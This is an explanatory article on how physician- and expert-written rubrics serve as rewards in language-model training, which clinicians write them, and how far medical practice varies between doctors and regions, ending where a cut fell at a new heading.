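# Whose clinical and professional standards expert-written rubric rewards encode

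## How does an expert's rubric become a training target?

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, each worth a number of points. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use rubrics both to measure how well a model answers questions and to train it to answer them differently. In training, the model writes answers, a grader scores them against the rubric, and a learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely. A score used this way is called a rubric reward.

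A computer can check a calculation or run a piece of code, but it can't check advice to a patient with back pain or a memo on a contract in the same way. Developers therefore pay physicians, lawyers and other professionals to write rubrics that list what a good answer contains. These experts draw on their own country's guidelines, the habits of their specialty, the routines of the places where they trained, and some personal taste. Competent professionals can differ on all of these, and a model trained on one expert's criteria learns that expert's version of good practice. Most of the evidence on the extent of this effect comes from medicine, with less from law and finance.

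### Scoring one answer

Rubrics vary in how detailed they are. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), separates holistic rubrics, which yield one overall grade, from analytic rubrics, which yield a grade for each of several dimensions, such as accuracy or clarity. Atomic rubrics are the most detailed, and each criterion in them is a single small proposition that the grader answers only yes or no.

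HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the most prominent atomic rubric collection in medicine. It contains 5,000 health conversations, some with members of the public and some with clinicians, and the model under test answers the last message in each. Every conversation has its own rubric. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10 points (*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, 2026). The weight is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault.

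The grader is usually another language model. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, who reused the original grading procedure on the mental-health conversations, describe it: the grader gets a separate request for each criterion and returns "true" or "false". There is no partial credit. The score of an answer is then

score = (sum of the weights of all met criteria) ÷ (sum of all positive weights).

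If a rubric offers 20 positive points, an answer that earns 12 of them and commits a fault worth −4 scores 8/20, or 0.4. An answer that commits the fault and earns no positive points scores −4/20, or −0.2. HealthBench keeps negative scores for individual conversations and clips only the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1.

A small change in a criterion's wording can change the grade. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) prints the instructions for its grader, which must mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it is missing, unless the missing part is in a list that begins with "such as", "for example" or "including". The instructions give the example of a criterion stating that iron supplements can cause gastrointestinal side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". An answer that mentions only cramps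 meets this criterion. The same answer would fail if the criterion listed the three symptoms without "such as".

### From scores to updates

A score by itself changes nothing in a model. The step from score to change most often runs through an algorithm with the name group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, commonly eight or sixteen.
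2. The grader scores each answer against the same rubric.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the word sequences in answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable. A cap on the size of each adjustment keeps training stable.

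Only differences within the group affect training, so a grader that is a little generous with every answer does little harm, because its generosity also raises the mean. Graders do differ in leniency in practice. Of the three grader models that Flathers and colleagues compared, the most lenient gave scores 0.077 above the overall mean of 0.524 and the strictest 0.045 below it, although all three ranked the 20 models under test almost identically. Subtracting the mean also means that if every answer in the group earns the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) set out to fix this problem in *ConRub-Med*.

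In a constructed example of how this process affects an expert's opinion, a patient asks a model about ordinary low back pain. The model writes four answers. Each earns 10 points for sound general advice, and two also recommend a routine scan. One rubric author gives the scan +6 because they think a careful answer should offer it, while another gives it −6 because they think it is needless.

| | Points earned | Positive points available | Score | Advantage |
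|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan worth +6: answers with the scan | 16 | 16 | 1.0 | +1 |
| Scan worth +6: answers without it | 10 | 16 | 0.625 | −1 |
| Scan worth −6: answers with the scan | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Scan worth −6: answers without it | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | +1 |

Under the first author's rubric, the mean score is 0.8125 and the standard deviation is 0.1875, so the two answers with the scan get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. Under the second author's rubric, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.3, and the signs are reversed. (These advantages use the population standard deviation. With the sample standard deviation, which Zhu and colleagues use, they are about ±0.87, with the same signs.) The first author's model learns to send patients for scans and the second author's model learns not to, although the four answers and the ten points of agreed good advice are the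 same. The calculation does not take into account which author has the better evidence.

If the first author had given the scan only +1, the advantages would still be +1 and −1, because the size of a weight matters only when criteria favor different answers. A third author who never thought about scans would write a rubric that gives all four answers 10 out of 10, so the model would learn nothing about imaging from this question.

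### Where the author's standard enters

An expert's standards thus enter a rubric through the sign and through what is omitted. The expert also chooses which matters deserve a criterion, how to word it, where to set the threshold for meeting it, and how many points it carries. A sample from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows these choices. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer advises a cautious partial correction of about 150. One criterion, worth 5 points, requires the formula. Another, also worth 5, requires a clear recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents, and a third gives 4 points for explaining why the first dose should be partial.

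Someone had to decide that the formula deserves as many points as the dose. The dose criterion also contains a threshold, so an answer that gave a different cautious dose, with good reasons for it, would lose those five points. The grader's task is to compare the answer with the criterion, not to reconsider the clinical question. Zhu and colleagues note that if a criterion is wrong, the grader judges every sampled answer to that question against it.

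A criterion's wording can also conflict with the sign of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues intend their "pitfall" criteria to describe avoiding an error, so that a good answer meets them and earns points. Yet the pitfall in the bicarbonate sample describes the error itself, failing to mention the risks of overcorrection, and has a weight of −1. One of their training variants gives every pitfall a weight of +0.9, so a grader that read this one literally would reward the omission.

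Under yes-or-no marking, an answer that gives no dose and one that gives a dangerous dose both score zero on the dose criterion. To score the dangerous dose lower, the rubric's author has to write a separate negative criterion or use a scheme like that of Zhu and colleagues, whose grader gives +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content.

Rezaei and colleagues analyze mathematically what happens when a rubric omits criteria. They assume that there is one true, complete set of criteria and that the rubric contains only part of it. They then prove that the gap between the update the model gets from the rubric and the update it would get from the complete set has an upper limit proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The assumption fails when two rubric writers disagree about scans, because each has a different complete set, and adding criteria brings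 the rubric closer to one of them at most.

### A benchmark and a reward

The same rubric can serve as a benchmark or as a reward, and its author's power differs greatly between the two uses. A benchmark measures a finished model. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on a separate collection of medical questions and answers, and used HealthBench's physician-written criteria only afterwards, to check that the models had kept their medical ability. Flathers and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have cited HealthBench in model cards or technical reports. A doubtful criterion in a benchmark distorts a reported number and perhaps a developer's choice between two models, whereas in a reward it changes the advice the model gives.

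HealthBench is public, so developers can use it for training as well as evaluation. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write answers that satisfied the criteria for 3,000 HealthBench conversations, then trained a small model to imitate them. The model's score on those conversations rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but it showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 conversations it had not seen. Imitation did not teach it the standard behind the answers. Reinforcement learning with a rubric reward does better on new questions, which is why it matters who writes the rubric even for cases the expert never saw.

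### What rubric training has achieved

*Rubrics as Rewards* was an early test of the idea in medicine, but physicians wrote none of the criteria in its main medical dataset. Gunjal and colleagues gave GPT-4o about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and had it derive a rubric for each, averaging 7.5 criteria. The reference answers stood in for expert judgment, so the rubrics reflected whatever standard those answers followed. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with GRPO.

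One study compared two ways of forming the reward. In the explicit variant, the grader marked whether the answer met each criterion, and a program added up the weights of the criteria met and divided by the sum of all weights. This differs from HealthBench's formula only where weights are negative. In the implicit variant, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The implicit variant did best, with a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training in which the grader rated answers without a rubric. It also shifts some authority from the rubric's author to the grader, which determines how much each criterion counts.

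One of their smaller experiments compared rubrics written by physicians with rubrics written by models. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% when the reward used the physicians' own criteria, 35.9% with model-written criteria that drew on reference answers, 32.0% with model-written criteria that didn't, and 23.9% with ratings that used no rubric. The closeness of the top two scores doesn't show that the author hardly matters as long as the criteria draw on some expert input. Two models can have the same average over 1,000 conversations and still give opposite advice in the few where their rubric writers disagree, as in the scan example.

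Zhu and colleagues held more things constant. They compared rubrics written by three different language models, training the same small model on the same 5,166 questions each time. Scores ranged from 23.6 to 26.0 on the hard part of HealthBench and from 37.5 to 45.0 on DiagnosisArena, a multiple-choice test of diagnosis. They trained each version only once, so some of the spread may be due to chance.

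Rezaei and colleagues used rubrics written by experts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with 33,554 weighted criteria for 1,864 training problems, or about 18 per problem. Before this training, the model scored 33.6 on held-out problems from the same set. Training on model-written rubrics raised the score to 37.1, and training on the experts' rubrics raised it to 39.2. The experts' rubrics gave better results here, but the test problems used rubrics from the same pool of experts, which favours a model that has learned their preferences.

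Their main proposal, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria to the rubric during training. At each step a language model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric misses and turns them into new criteria with positive weights, about eight per question. The score rose further, to 41.5, but roughly three in ten criteria in the reward now came from o3-mini. For a question on the synthesis of a chemical, the human author had rewarded plans with fewer than five major steps and penalised expensive reagents. No chemist wrote the criteria that o3-mini added, though one might welcome them. They rewarded purification procedures, reaction monitoring and advice on scaling up.

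### From single cases to general principles

An expert can write criteria for only so many questions. *ClinAlign*, from Ant Group and two Chinese universities, aims to extend clinicians' judgment to questions no clinician has reviewed. It begins with 7,034 medical questions from public chatbot data, each with two competing answers. Three physicians independently chose the better answer, and the majority decided. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric to fit that choice. One physician proposed corrections and a second checked them, repeating the process until both agreed. This took one round in three quarters of cases.

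The next stage turns these rubrics into general rules. Working with physicians, the team sorted medical questions by urgency, uncertainty, whether the user is a professional, and 21 types of task. GPT-5.1 assigned each rubric to the categories it fit. Within each category, software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and GPT-5.1 condensed roughly 60 of them at a time into one sentence, for up to three rounds. Physicians edited the results into 119 principles. Under one principle, the model should respond to a possible emergency with calm language and ordered next steps, including when and where to seek care. Under another, it should avoid a definitive diagnosis when only an examination can settle the uncertainty.

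To write a rubric for a new question, GPT-5.1 classifies the question, retrieves the matching principles (about 23 on average) and rewrites them as 7 to 20 criteria specific to that question. Lyu and colleagues did this for 16,872 additional questions. On the hard subset of HealthBench, their small model scored 5.2% before training, 22.9% after training on the physician-edited rubrics, and 24.4% after training on rubrics generated from the principles for the same questions. With the additional questions, it reached 27.2%.

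It is less clear how much of this improvement came from the physicians. The model had already reached 21.2% with GPT-5.1's unedited drafts, so the edits added 1.7 points. On a separate test of medical safety and ethics, the model scored lower with the edited rubrics (81.7) than with the drafts (85.3). But the drafts were based on the physicians' choice between two answers, so they already reflected some clinical judgment.

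Condensing 60 sentences into one is also likely to remove a criterion that one physician wrote for one unusual case. Habits common to many of the 111 participating physicians will survive, whether they rest on evidence or on shared training, and will then enter the rubrics for thousands of questions that none of those physicians has read.

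## Who writes the rubrics?

HealthBench's 262 physicians cover 26 specialties and, according to OpenAI, "have practiced in 60 countries". Fierce Healthcare's launch article, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, repeated that phrase and included a comment from Nigam Shah of Stanford Health Care, who shortened it to "262 physicians from 60 countries". *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, also describes the physicians as "from" 60 countries.

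The shorter version changes the meaning, because one doctor can count towards several of the 60 countries. A doctor who trained in Lagos, spent two years in London and now works in Boston has practised in three, and her criteria may reflect how doctors practise in any of them. Neither wording shows how many criteria come from each country.

HealthBench averages about 19 conversations and 185 criteria per physician, and 4.4 physicians per country, but a very uneven cohort could have the same averages. For example, if 203 of the physicians worked in the United States and the other 59 each worked in a different country, the cohort would still span 60 countries, with 77% of its members in one. If each of those 59 wrote only ten criteria, together they would have written 1.2% of the total. This split is invented, and the real one may be far more even.

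The average of 19 conversations per physician also depends on each rubric having a single author. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench cases for Japan and found contradictions in the originals, such as a rubric that gave both +7 and −10 points for stopping a medication. The paper attributes the contradictions to several physicians writing criteria that nobody reconciled. If many rubrics had several authors, the average physician contributed to more than 19 conversations.

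In *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*, Becker's names 13 HealthBench contributors, all at American health systems, including Stanford, UCSF, Mass General Brigham and Mount Sinai. The list covers only contributors with a health-system affiliation and makes up 5% of the cohort, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all contributors are American. It does show that some of the rubric writers work at large teaching hospitals, where specialists and scanners are readily available.

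The makeup of this group also matters for model training. In announcing its healthcare products, OpenAI (2026) wrote that more than 260 licensed physicians "across 60 countries of practice" had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs, and that their feedback had directly informed model training. That is about 2,300 outputs per physician. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* later put the total above 700,000. A company spokesperson told Becker's that many of these physicians had also worked on HealthBench. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't specify whether the feedback took the form of rubric rewards. The announcement also includes no breakdown of the physicians by country, sex, age, seniority, language or type of practice, and no explanation of how OpenAI found, screened or paid them.

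### Cohorts in China and Japan

Other projects have smaller cohorts and describe them in more detail. *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese benchmark from Alibaba with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria per case, gives the fullest account. Its 141 licensed physicians worked in three separate groups. 119 of the physicians wrote cases and rubrics, and the other 22 only checked them.

| Group | Authors | Cases | Cases per author | Criteria per author |
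|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | about 1,800 | 18 | 540 |
| B | 12 | 200 | 17 | 500 |
| C | 7 | about 500 | 71 | 2,140 |

The last two columns follow from the first two and the fixed 30 criteria per case. The average across the whole project was 21 cases per author, but the seven authors in group C, 6% of the total, wrote about a fifth of the benchmark. They decided which criteria belonged to each of their cases, but they didn't each write 2,140 new ones, because only about 42% of criteria are unique to one case. The figures for each group are also averages, so one author in group A could have written 60 cases and another two.

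All 100 authors in group A were attending physicians at tertiary hospitals, the large referral centres at the top of China's hospital system. Nineteen physicians senior to them checked 10% to 30% of each author's work, depending on the quality they had seen so far, and could send a case back up to three times before dropping it. The senior physicians' idea of a good rubric therefore had some influence on the authors' rubrics. In group C, reviewers checked the medical content of about 80% of submissions.

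*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also drew its clinicians from tertiary hospitals. The 14 clinicians came from seven hospitals in China and represented ten specialties. Seven wrote the criteria, three checked the evidence, two set the scope and the rules for writing, and two settled disputes. A doctor at a township clinic, with fewer tests available and the nearest specialist hours away, might want different criteria for the same patient.

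In Japan, Hisada and colleagues worked with eight licensed physicians, seven of them board-certified, in cardiology, gastroenterology, obstetrics and gynaecology, and neurology. The team sampled 300 candidate cases across 15 specialties. Five specialists then took the sets matching their fields, 10 to 20 cases each and 80 in all, so the choice of physicians also determined which cases the benchmark contains. Each set mixed specialty cases with general ones, so a cardiologist could be the first to decide what a good answer to an ordinary primary-care question should include. Two other physicians then reviewed every case.

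*PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests models on tasks in electronic health records, spread its reviewers even more thinly, with eleven physicians reviewing 100 tasks from 21 subspecialties. About half of the subspecialties had no reviewer from the field, unless some of the physicians practise in more than one.

### What "physician-written" means

HealthBench Professional is a later set of 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes its rubrics as "physician-developed". Phrases like this are used for very different amounts of work. In *ClinConsensus*, a physician spent 8 to 16 hours on each case, depending on its difficulty, and a checker spent another 2 to 4 hours.

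Lyu and colleagues, whose rubrics went directly into training, report 632.2 hours for 7,034 questions, or 5.4 minutes per question. If that total includes all the physicians' work, those 5.4 minutes had to cover three votes on the better answer and at least two readings of the drafted rubric. The Chinese benchmark took about a hundred times as long per question. Someone with a minute to read 7 to 20 criteria can spot a dangerous one, but is less likely to notice the absence of one they would have included if writing the list from scratch.

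More time doesn't necessarily lead to more rewriting. The specialists on the Japanese project accepted the language model's proposal for 80.7% of criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. Hisada and colleagues take this as a sign that the drafts were good, and the two later reviewers had no objection to 93.6% of criteria. Those reviewers didn't know which criteria a model had drafted, so deference to the model can't fully explain their approval, but they were still judging a finished list. When physicians mainly edit, much of the standard comes from the model's draft and the source rubric, so describing the physicians only partly explains who wrote it.

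### How recruitment narrows a cohort

**Language.** *ClinConsensus* describes HealthBench as "English-authored", although its conversations are in many languages. A Brazilian physician who can write detailed clinical criteria in English has probably read more English-language guidance than most of her colleagues, and may have trained abroad. Rubrics can still include local knowledge. For example, the original HealthBench rubric for a chest-pain conversation in Brazilian Portuguese required Brazilian emergency numbers. It is harder to tell whether less visible habits, such as how soon to prescribe an antibiotic, also reflect the patient's country.

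Lyu and colleagues paid $24 an hour, or about $137 for each of their 111 physicians. *ClinConsensus* cost roughly 1.6 million yuan, which works out to 40 to 46 yuan for each hour it reports, before any share taken by the companies that supplied the physicians. The paper gives the total as an order of magnitude, so the hourly figure is equally rough. Rates like these are likely to attract younger doctors, doctors in countries with lower salaries, and people with a particular interest in AI. A senior surgeon in a rich country earns far more per hour. Still, the *ClinAlign* cohort included chief physicians, and its largest groups came from surgery and internal medicine.

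A developer that recruits rubric writers through hospitals it already works with will find doctors at those hospitals. One that buys the work from a vendor gets whoever has signed up with the vendor and passed its screening. *ClinConsensus* treats the terms of its vendor contracts as commercially confidential, so outsiders can't check what the vendors asked for.

Rubric authors also have to accept the developer's idea of a rubric. Those in group A of the Chinese benchmark had to complete training and a pilot round before they could contribute, and every case needed exactly 30 yes-or-no criteria. They could consult a bank of 73 general criteria, one of which asks for Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian and pan-Asian ones, then those written mainly for other populations. A physician can follow that instruction without holding the view behind it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical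 reasoning in large language models* required each criterion to describe a single expected or prohibited behaviour. A doctor who believes that the right advice depends on what the patient says next may find this format frustrating and leave the rubrics to colleagues who are more comfortable with checklists.

These filters also apply outside medicine. Chen and colleagues mention PRBench, for which 182 legal and financial professionals wrote the rubrics, and ProfBench, whose 38 experts were not allowed to use language models while writing. The ban keeps a model's phrasing out of the criteria, but it also excludes professionals who now draft everything with a model.

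### Does the author's background matter?

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (2025) that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion "risks codifying regional biases and individual clinician idiosyncrasies". They expect the most harm in low- and middle-income countries, because guidelines differ there and the benchmark has little on neglected tropical diseases. They propose tying rewards to date-stamped versions of clinical practice guidelines, which are recommendations published by medical societies and public bodies. The warning is plausible, but the available data on individual physicians come from grading responses rather than writing rubrics.

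*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of HealthBench's 262 physicians on whether answers met one of 34 criteria. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in these judgments. Seven physicians were unusually lenient or strict, but removing their votes changed the overall rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Seniority also seems to make little difference to leniency. For *ClinConsensus*, two groups of Chinese physicians graded the same answers. The group made up mostly of residents marked 51.0% of criteria as met, and the group made up mostly of attending physicians marked 54.3%.

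So physicians are about equally strict, on average, when someone else has written the criterion. This doesn't show which criteria they would have written themselves. The two rubric authors in the scan example disagree about whether an answer should recommend a scan, but a study of their grading would miss this because they would agree on whether an answer had recommended one.

These figures also don't show whether a physician's country of training, sex or age matters. The HealthBench graders have anonymous IDs, and Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer even their specialties from the cases they graded. A direct test would be to give the same conversations to physicians who differ in one of these respects and compare the criteria they write. Each conversation would need several physicians of each kind, since a single pair would differ in many other ways.

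### A disclosure that would answer the question

A useful description of a cohort would let readers work out how much of the rubric each kind of author wrote. The number of physicians from each country isn't enough, because ten physicians from one country may have written fewer criteria than one physician from another. The table lists what such a description needs and compares it with *ClinConsensus*'s description of its three groups.

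| Item | What the account gives |
|---|---|
| Recruitment and pay | Approximate total cost and hours per case; vendor terms confidential |
| Places of training and practice, with criteria from each | China; no breakdown by province |
| Type of workplace | Tertiary hospitals for group A; nothing for B and C |
| Seniority | Job grades for A and B; at least three years' experience for C |
| Sex and age | Nothing |
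| Authors in each specialty | Nothing, though the cases cover 36 specialties |
| Criteria per author | Averages that a reader can calculate for each group |
| Who wrote and who checked | Numbers for A and C, and the depth of review for each group |
| Financial interests | Nothing |

The account is detailed enough to show that seven people wrote a fifth of the cases. HealthBench's public figures would not show this kind of concentration. The account is weakest on the personal and regional details that Mutisya and colleagues warn about. For instance, a reader can't tell whether the authors came from Shanghai and Beijing or from all over China.

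The most informative addition would be an anonymous author ID on every criterion. HealthBench already has such IDs for its graders, and the 2.4% could not have been calculated without them. Hisada and colleagues instead release the history of every criterion, including whether it came from the translation, the language model or a specialist, and the physicians' reasons for changing it. With author IDs, a developer could remove one person's criteria from a rubric reward, retrain the model and see which advice changes.

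Privacy limits how much a developer can publish. If a cohort has only one ophthalmologist from Ghana, her country and specialty identify her, and anyone could look up every criterion she wrote. The Chinese team withholds physicians' identifiers for this reason. Grouping countries into regions and ages into ten-year bands would protect most authors. A developer could also publish how many criteria came from each region without linking individual criteria to a person.

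## How far do competent clinicians differ in practice?

Removing one physician's criteria from a rubric changes a model's advice only if other physicians would have written different criteria. Researchers have studied differences among doctors since the 1930s. They compare how often similar patients in different places receive a given treatment, and they call the differences practice variation.

### Counting operations

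In 1938 the physician Alison Glover made the earliest large study of differences in practice, comparing tonsillectomy rates between local education authorities, whose medical staff decided which children to send for surgery. The highest average rate for 1932–1936 was 3.8 per 1,000 and the lowest was 0.3, a thirteenfold difference, according to *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy* (van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues, 2020). Glover found such gaps between similar neighbourhoods with similar illnesses, and he attributed them to medical opinion. *‘A Wicked Operation’?* (Dwyer-Hemmings, 2018) reports that British surgeons removed the tonsils of at least 80,000 schoolchildren a year at the start of the twentieth century. In 1930s England, seven children a month died from the operation, according to *Curious incidence & evidence-based policy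 making* (Bevan, 2018).

School doctors of the time had noticed the problem too. The Medical Officer of Health for Acton, in west London, compared neighbouring districts and found that they differed most in how many children were said to need their tonsils out. He doubted that anyone could set a standard all doctors would accept. The Medical Officer of Health for nearby Ealing (1933) reported that outside practitioners had removed the tonsils of 5.4% of the children, only about half of whom had any history of symptoms. Typically the family doctor had visited about another complaint, seen large tonsils and advised removal.

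Bevan also describes an exercise in which doctors chose 60% of 1,000 American schoolchildren for surgery. Another doctor then examined the other 400 and chose half, a third chose half of the remaining 200, and a fourth chose half of the last 100. Van Munster and colleagues place the children in England but give almost the same totals, 61% at first and 94% by the end. The doctors seem to have judged each child against the others they were examining rather than against a fixed threshold.

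John Wennberg, an epidemiologist at Dartmouth Medical School, turned this kind of comparison into a method called small-area analysis. It assigns each town to the hospital its residents normally use, then divides the number of treatments by the hospital area's whole population, including people who never saw a doctor. Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn applied it to Vermont in *Small area variations in health care delivery* (1973) and found wide differences in resources, use and spending between neighbouring communities. Wennberg later calculated that tonsillectomies in Maine cost 85 cents per resident in areas with low rates and $4.55 in areas with high rates, according to Dartmouth Medicine. In Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *modus operandi* (1984), he attributed the variation to professional uncertainty, arguing that its range reflects how far physicians disagree about the best way to diagnose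 and treat a condition.

The Dartmouth Atlas, which Wennberg founded, extended the method to the whole United States. It uses insurance claims to compare 306 hospital referral regions, as Managed Care's *9 Ways To Reduce Unwarranted Variation* describes.

Raw rates can mislead if one area has more children of the age at which tonsils cause trouble. Researchers can adjust for case mix, the make-up of the patient population, by estimating what each area's rate would be if all areas had the same mix of ages and sexes. Only seven of the 21 studies that van Munster and colleagues reviewed did so.

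| Place and period | Lowest and highest tonsillectomy rates per 1,000 | Ratio | Adjusted for age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1932–1936 | 0.3 and 3.8 | 13 | No |
| Scotland, 1990 | 3.6 and 8.0 | 2 | No |
| Italy, published 2009 | 2.9 and 12.5 | 4 | Yes |
| England, 2005–2010 | 1.0 and 7.5 | 7 | No |
| England, NHS Atlas, 2012 | 0.8 and 5.0 | 6 | Yes |

The studies cover different age groups, so their ratios are easier to compare than their rates. Even the ratios depend on how many areas a study includes and how small they are, because a small area can have an extreme rate by chance. Leaving out the highest and lowest rates reduced the NHS Atlas's range from sixfold to 2.9-fold. A French study used a statistic that removes the variation expected by chance and found a value of 7.6, where values above 5 indicate differences in practice style or medical discretion. Variation in France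 was still lower than in England or the United States.

Differences between countries are about as large. Rates of tonsil and adenoid surgery in 1998 ranged from 19 per 10,000 children in Canada to 118 in Northern Ireland. But a country that uses one treatment often may use another rarely. The Netherlands and Belgium, for example, removed many children's adenoids but gave few antibiotics for ear infections. A Dutch and a Canadian rubric author might therefore disagree about the whole treatment plan for a child with earache.

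### When variation is unwarranted

Patients differ, so some variation in their care is desirable. Wennberg (2011), in *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice*, calls variation unwarranted when neither illness nor patient preference explains it. He divides care into three categories.

**Effective care** is care whose benefits far outweigh its risks, such as regular eye examinations for people with diabetes. Everyone who needs it under evidence-based guidelines should get it, so the right rate is 100%, and unwarranted variation usually means that some patients go without.

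**Preference-sensitive care** involves a choice between reasonable treatments with different benefits and drawbacks. The right treatment rate is the one that would result from well-informed patients' choices. Tonsillectomy for recurrent sore throats is largely preference-sensitive, since a 2014 review that Bevan cites found that it might benefit children slightly.

**Supply-sensitive care** includes specialist visits, scans and hospital stays for chronic illness, where there is little evidence on how often patients need them. Use tends to rise with the number of beds and specialists nearby. Bevan cites Wennberg's 1987 comparison of Boston and New Haven, two cities with famous medical schools. Hospitals spent about $900 per resident on inpatient care in Boston and $450 in New Haven. The difference came mainly from admissions for conditions where doctors vary widely in whether they admit patients.

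Wennberg concludes that doctors' willingness and ability to offer treatment accounts for much of the variation. The Health Foundation, a British charity, notes that it is hard to know which variations are unwarranted. Claims data record ages and diagnoses but not how ill a patient felt or what they wanted. One reply to *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice* argued that regional differences in tonsillectomy reflect differences in how the disease presents. Van Munster and colleagues can't rule this out, because hardly any of the studies they reviewed could relate the variation to possible causes.

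Patients who move to another region offer a better test. The closer their use of care shifts to the new region's level, the more of the regional difference comes from the place rather than the patients. In *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016) applied this test to older Americans. They attributed 40 to 50% of the regional variation in use to the patients' own health and preferences, and the rest to the place. So the objection is about half right, at least for total use of care by older Americans. The share due to place reflects hospital capacity as well as doctors' opinions, so only part of it could appear in a rubric.

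### Noise within and between doctors

Regional averages hide differences between individual doctors. In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe three sources of unwanted differences in judgment among professionals who ought to be interchangeable, such as judges in one court or doctors in one clinic. Level noise is a difference in averages, as when one cardiologist sends more patients for an angiogram than a colleague does. Stable pattern noise is a lasting difference in how individuals respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is the effect of passing circumstances. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the last two with a doctor who always refers farmers with chest pain because he once missed a diagnosis in a farmer, and who tells another patient it's a muscle strain because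 the clinic is running late.

If each kind of noise is measured as a standard deviation, the squares add up:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The book groups the last two terms together as pattern noise.

Dlugos and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of medical decisions and found level noise in eight and pattern noise in seven, including occasion noise in three. These counts don't show how common each kind is. None of the studies had set out to measure noise, so the reviewers assigned the labels themselves, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they classified intensive-care physicians' tendency to order many interventions whatever the case as stable pattern noise, although a general tendency to order more fits their own definition of level noise.

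The most useful study in the review is a 1982 survey by Rutkow, who asked surgeons whether they would operate on patients described on paper and later asked them again. In 12 of the 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed. How much the surgeons agreed with one another depended on the case. More than 90% gave the same answer in only five of the 19 test cases, but agreement exceeded 95% in eight of nine control cases.

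Pathologists also sometimes disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, asked pathologists from eight US states to read 60 breast biopsy slides twice, at least nine months apart. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a later paper on a new imaging technique, cites what appear to be their results, though it gives the interval as six months. It reports that pathologists repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) and 53% for atypia, a benign but suspicious change.

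In *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) compared individual pathologists' readings with the diagnosis of a three-member panel. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that the readings matched the panel's diagnosis in 75.3% of 6,900 interpretations overall, and in 48% for atypia. On atypia, pathologists agreed with their own earlier readings only slightly more often than with the panel. Self-agreement and agreement with a panel are different measures, but their similar rates suggest that much of the apparent difference between pathologists is inconsistency within each of them.

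A low overall figure can also reflect a hard set of slides. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports an estimate that, for breast biopsies in general, panels would confirm 92.3% of all diagnoses but only about 38% of atypia diagnoses. Similarly, a rubric collection with mostly routine questions could have high overall agreement and still contain a few questions on which the choice of author matters a great deal.

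An author's steady habits, such as a lasting preference for early referral, are a greater concern for a rubric reward than her occasional lapses, because the model can learn a preference that recurs across rubrics. An author might also reward early referral in one rubric only because she wrote it after a bad day in the clinic, then leave it out of the next. Such lapses partly cancel out over hundreds of rubrics, although a lapse remains in any criterion that only one question tests. The small physician effect that Borgohain and Mariathas found in HealthBench, and equate with level noise, concerns grading, not rubric writing. A developer could separate lapses from habits by having authors write new rubrics for some of their old conversations several months later and comparing them with the originals.

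### From what doctors do to what they write

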